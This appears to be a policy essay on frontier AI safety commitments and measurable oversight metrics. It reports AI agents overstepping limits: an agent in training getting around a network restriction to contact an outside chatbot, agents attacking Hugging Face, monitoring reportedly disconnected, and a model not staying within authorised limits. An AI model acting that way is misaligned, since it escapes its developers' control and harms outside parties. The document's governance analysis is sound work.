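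Anthropic changed the promise itself. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. But Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Version 3, of February 2026, went further. The Future of Life Institute reports one reviewer's judgement that Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to "consider" pausing, depending on what competitors do. Reviewers made similar complaints about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade.

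Anthropic's policy allowed changes with the board's approval, so rewriting it was not a breach. The rewrite is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, whose promise not to develop or deploy has no stated exception for what competitors do. But proving a breach of that commitment would require showing that Anthropic had gone ahead with a model above one of its thresholds without adequate safeguards. Although Anthropic weakened the promise publicly, few people outside the company can tell whether it has built or released anything that the old promise would have stopped.

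A good argument for the change is that a cautious company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less cautious one. American banks made much the same complaint before the first Basel accord, which addressed it by setting a common minimum for capital.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The dispute over the law began that February, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

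Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company said its framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said the model lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group whose president sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, said it didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

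A numerical limit would have settled only part of this dispute. Clearer drafting would have shown whether the framework required one condition or two. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to assess whether the model had long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for working independently. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was so imprecise that a fixed limit might not have ended the argument.

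Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and called its approach precautionary. If a cautious rating brings extra legal duties, the next company may rate its model less cautiously.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, several states' attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026). They cited press reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. An investigator with a subpoena could establish whether that happened without having to define "adequate".

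### Whether this is mock compliance

Andrew Walter expects mock compliance where outsiders press hard for a commitment, keeping it is expensive, and few people can check. Some of the record on the White House pledges fits this pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which costs little, is easy to see and serves as good advertising. Only Anthropic showed evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, which costs money and is hard to see from outside.

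However, the scoring method partly produces this pattern. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected, so Wang and colleagues' figures can't distinguish mock compliance from secrecy.

Companies also failed to keep commitments that are easy to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published a safety framework by 2025. Stelling and colleagues name only six, so even this count depends on who does it. Half of the 16 White House signatories scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, even though a reward scheme has to be public to work. Walter's theory doesn't predict these failures. Weak pressure after the signing is a more likely cause, since the White House never set up a way to monitor the pledges.

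The pause pledges don't fit well either, because the companies openly weakened them instead of keeping them in name only. SB 53 may be part of the reason. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a strict promise it might not keep has become a legal risk. Anthropic published its new policy the month after the law took effect. The timing is only suggestive, because the argument about competitors would explain the change without SB 53.

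If the law does push companies this way, they would keep their promises because the promises require little, so mock compliance is a poor description of the danger. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### The pauses of 2026

Two companies stopped work when no number required it, which is the best evidence against a cynical reading of these commitments. On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

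OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. According to press reports, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These delays must have been expensive for companies competing to have the best model, which suggests the companies wanted to do more than look safe.

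The August pause is weaker evidence than the September one. The attack on Hugging Face was already public and involved more than 17,000 automated actions, as KQED reported, and the attorneys general had written to OpenAI two weeks before the announcement. A company under that much scrutiny has a strong reason to stop, regardless of its framework. OpenAI says it found the September problem in its own training run and disclosed it.

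Both pauses came after an agent had got out of its test or training environment, although safety frameworks are meant to stop a company before that point. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. It said it would restart training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell whether that confidence is justified. By contrast, investors can watch a bank's capital ratio recover after it falls into the buffer.

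### The case for commitments without numbers

Defenders of qualitative commitments say the science is too immature for fixed limits. Stelling and colleagues concede that broad discretion may be pragmatic while there is so much technical uncertainty. Google DeepMind describes its own thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". An early limit would probably be set on the wrong measure, and companies would then work to meet it. Auditors face this problem too, and Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming.

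xAI shows how an early number can fare. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Either the thresholds were premature or xAI dropped a limit once it got in the way. Outsiders could at least notice the change and ask about it, because the draft had numbers to compare with the test results. They couldn't have done that with the word "acceptable".

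The argument that the science is too young for numbers is strong for thresholds but weak for most other AI safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored risk analysis, which includes thresholds, separately from governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best existing practices of its competitors would score only 39% on risk analysis but 75% on governance, yet the median company scored about the same on both, 17% and 20%. Eight of the 12 frameworks scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk and seven scored zero on internal audit, although neither requires progress in measuring AI.

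All 12 also scored zero on a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to something close to this. Constantin reports that outside teams will get desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same access as internal risk staff, and will be free to publish what they find. This commitment has no number either, but outsiders will be able to see whether the evaluators arrive and whether they publish anything critical.

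## Proposals for measurable AI safety requirements

Evaluators embedded in an AI company can report what they find, but they have no agreed figure to compare it with. Researchers, lawmakers and AI companies have suggested several such figures. One proposal is modeled on the Basel ratios, and another would cap the estimated probability of a disaster, as nuclear regulators do. Auditors could also grade how thoroughly they have checked a company. A regulator might adopt some figures that developers already publish about their own work.

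### A ratio modelled on Basel

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the Basel rules most directly. The proposal covers models that a developer uses inside its own company, before or instead of releasing them. It starts with Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), the counterpart of a bank's risk-weighted assets:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute. A is its autonomy, on a scale where 1 is the most independent system in the industry. R is its reach, on a scale where 1 is the most widely used model.

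Two other figures measure how well the developer knows the model. Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) is the total number of hours experts spent attacking the model to find flaws, with each tester's hours weighted for independence and access. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model refuses dangerous requests, follows policy and limits its use of tools under pressure from testers.

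Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, its ECAR is 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, and its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which raise the ECAR to 6.4 × 10^25, above the 5 × 10^25 threshold for the strictest category. Incomplete disclosure can therefore put an AI system in a stricter category, much as poor loss records can raise a bank's capital requirement.

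The agent's testing looks generous until the weights are applied:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team, full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team, can fine-tune the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute, can only send requests | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest category requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. The agent has 588 hours and a score of 0.62. The developer would have to isolate it further from outside networks, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, admit no new users and put it through an independent evaluation.

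Unlike the Basel rules, Mehta's proposal doesn't divide any of these figures by another. A capital ratio makes sense because both figures are amounts of money, and each dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of losses. Hours of testing don't absorb losses, so Mehta sets a separate minimum for them.

That minimum measures effort. The developer could make up the missing 412 hours by having its own team work another 1,370, about nine weeks' work for four people, without the team finding a flaw or the developer fixing one. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, and argues only that an untested one is more uncertain. This is a fair reason to treat untested models cautiously, but it doesn't make 1,000 hours a sign of safety. Counting the serious flaws that testers find and the developer fixes would give a regulator more information, although it would also reward a developer for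 hiring testers who find few.

The robustness score comes closer to measuring safety. It also has the weaknesses of any evaluation score.

An agent's ECAR can fall because a competitor grows, a problem that risk-weighted assets don't have. If a rival doubles the reach of the most widely used model, the agent's reach falls from 0.15 to 0.075 and its ECAR halves, although neither the agent nor its users have changed. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, which suits a regulator watching the whole sector, but it is a defect in a compliance metric because a competitor's launch could move a developer into a milder category.

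Nobody has tried the scheme. The weights and minimums are illustrative, and Mehta suggests a pilot at one company to set them. To prevent gaming, Mehta borrows from the output floor and would require developers to publish scores from a standard table for autonomy and reach next to their own. Mehta concedes that AI has no balance sheet to audit, and that precise-looking figures might give false assurance. The 0.70 is a guess until someone tests whether two trained assessors give the same agent the same autonomy score, which a pilot could do.

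### A limit on estimated risk

In nuclear power, the government decides how much accident risk is acceptable, and the operator has to prove that its plant meets the limit. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that in the United States, the risk of damage to a reactor's core has to be below one in 10,000 per year of operation, and the risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million. If 100 reactors were at the first limit, one of them would suffer core damage about once a century.

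Britain relies on judgement rather than a numerical limit. Operators have to show that they have reduced risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, and the regulator judges each plant separately. Regulators can therefore rely on judgement even in a mature industry with plenty of data, which weakens the claim that AI safety needs a single limit.

The harm from an AI disaster is easier to define than its probability. Anthropic's draft federal bill already defines a disaster by its damage and casualties. A risk limit would also set the highest acceptable probability of such a disaster in a year.

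Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to produce estimates of this kind for hacking. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and split the yearly loss from each into four factors:

Expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

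Suppose 200 gangs each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If every factor could be twice as high or half as high, the true figure could lie anywhere from $1.25 million to $320 million. Errors rarely all point the same way, so the likely range is narrower, but modest uncertainty about each factor still produces a wide range.

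An attacker has to complete every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Six steps with a 60% chance each give a 5% chance overall. If AI raised each step to 80%, the overall chance would be 26%.

To estimate how much AI changes these factors, Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate each factor again, supposing that a model could solve a particular task from a hacking test. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each gave about 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, then discussed them with the others and revised them. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

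In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Over the whole model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The human experts weren't consistent either. One gave a figure three times lower than the starting value for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked that value.

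In two scenarios, access to current AI reduced the expected losses. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the ones in the starting estimates. The second effect comes from the method. For quantities, the researchers calculated the average as:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

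If the most likely number of attackers is 50 and the range is 10 to 1,000, the average is about 202. Narrowing the range to 10 to 200 lowers the average to 68, which cuts the estimated risk by two thirds even though the best guess is still 50.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The AI they call "current" dates from October 2025, and models have become much better at hacking since then.

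The main objection to a risk limit is that there is no loss history to check the estimates against. Hackers don't publish their failures, victims often hide successful attacks, and data more than a year old may be out of date. The risk of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate because none has happened. It would take about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below one in 10,000.

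Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with meltdowns, which are too rare to count, so they combine the failure rates of parts that break more often, such as pumps and valves. This is the best argument for splitting an attack into steps, as Murray and colleagues do. But attackers, unlike pumps and valves, change their methods when defenders block them. A failure rate for one model may also not apply to its replacement.

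An AI regulator could set fixed values for the number of attackers or the damage per attack, as the Basel Committee did for some borrowers that rarely default, but it would first need a better basis for choosing those values.

Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain numbers because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. This argument is persuasive and would justify requiring developers to publish a risk model, but it doesn't yet justify a legal limit. When panels' estimates differ tenfold, a developer could meet or break the limit depending on which panel it asked.

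### Graded audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading audits, which describe how far readers can trust an auditor's conclusions and don't require anyone to estimate the risk. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors look mainly at particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers, and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

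An audit's AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much confidence to place in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible, while an AAL-1 audit finds that a competitor's are better. Investors would therefore make a serious mistake if they treated the level as a safety rating, and companies would have a strong incentive to advertise it as one. The level is useful only alongside the auditor's conclusion, just as a margin of error is useful only alongside a poll result.

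Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to lapse once its assumptions no longer hold, for example after a company changes its model. To keep audit quality high, they propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

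The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

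The law requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established body of rules. AI safety has no equally settled rules, so two auditors could test the same company in quite different depth. LegiScan's summary mentions rules on access and on publishing the results, but no grade or score. Adding the assurance levels would at least show readers how deeply each auditor had looked.

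In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerages under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class". It would then work with federal agencies and the US National Labs to test those models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception.

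Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. A week later, Kahn wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that the idea was gaining support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from the day it began work.

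A required pass would work much like a capital minimum, since anyone could see which models had one. The pass would measure adequacy, while the benchmark scores that define a frontier model serve as an entry threshold. Hassabis doesn't propose a pass mark, though setting one is the hardest part. He would update the tests about every three months to keep up with the models. This answers the complaint that regulation is too slow, but a pass in March would not be equivalent to a pass in September.

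He also expects companies to want the "Frontier Lab" label for its prestige, and they probably would while testing is voluntary. But once a failed test could keep a product off the American market, a company near the threshold would have a reason to score just below it, so the body would have to run the qualifying benchmarks itself.

### Figures that developers publish about themselves

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research its Claude models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of that work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings may be accurate but are not independent.

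Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, which is a good reason to measure this inside AI companies. Scores on one benchmark, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. A model that can do this may or may not speed up development of the next model.

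Anthropic also tests for a sustained twofold speed-up of AI progress. Neither this speed-up nor the share of work that Claude leads can be calculated from the other. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Doubling the pace this way would mean removing half of the working time. But Claude may also speed up work that people lead, and some experiments have to wait for computing capacity however quickly people or Claude design them.

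The speed-up test also needs an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic has used a survey of how its staff use its models as part of its evidence on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the company's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, because the survey's sample was too small and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

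Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish this. But a reader who wants to know whether the company has passed the twofold threshold has two opinions and no way to recalculate either. The company also has mixed incentives, because a high automation figure impresses investors but a high speed-up figure could lead to stricter safeguards.

### The five tests, and who supplies the inputs

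| Test | Mehta's three figures | Limit on estimated risk | Graded audit | R&D Automation Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, same number | Only with a standard table for autonomy and reach | No; panels have differed more than tenfold | Perhaps for the level, less so for the findings | Unknown, since only Anthropic's models have rated the work |
| Scaled to size | Only the robustness score | Yes, once someone decides whether it applies per model or per company | Yes | Yes, as a percentage |
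| Outsider can check it | Hardly; the hours are in company records | The reasoning, if published | Only the published part | No |
| Moves with the risk | The robustness score does, the hours weakly | Yes, by definition | The findings may, the level doesn't | Only with the risk of very fast AI development |
| Minimum or maximum with consequences | Proposed | In force for nuclear plants, not for AI | Proposed by Hassabis; no pass mark in Illinois | None |

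A risk limit would depend most on a public body. Police, intelligence agencies, insurers and victims hold the data on attackers and victims, and no developer could collect it. A government would also have to choose the limit, because deciding how many deaths a year are tolerable isn't a technical question.

Mehta's figures need an outside body to collect them, because a developer can count its own training compute and testing hours but can't see how autonomous or widely used its rivals' models are. Mehta suggests that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collect the reports and CAISI do the technical work, though neither currently has the power to require developers to submit them.

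In graded audits, the company supplies the records and the auditor produces the findings, so the public body only has to define the levels and check the auditors. Hassabis's proposal requires much more, because the standards body would write and run the tests. That body would be private and mostly funded by the companies it tested, so its independence would depend on government oversight.

The self-reported figures already exist because developers can calculate them without outside help, but this also makes them hard to trust. A regulator could test them as the Basel Committee tested banks' models, by giving several companies the same sample of research tasks and asking each to rate how much of the work the AI led. If the ratings agreed, the regulator could reasonably compare 26% at one company with 26% at another.
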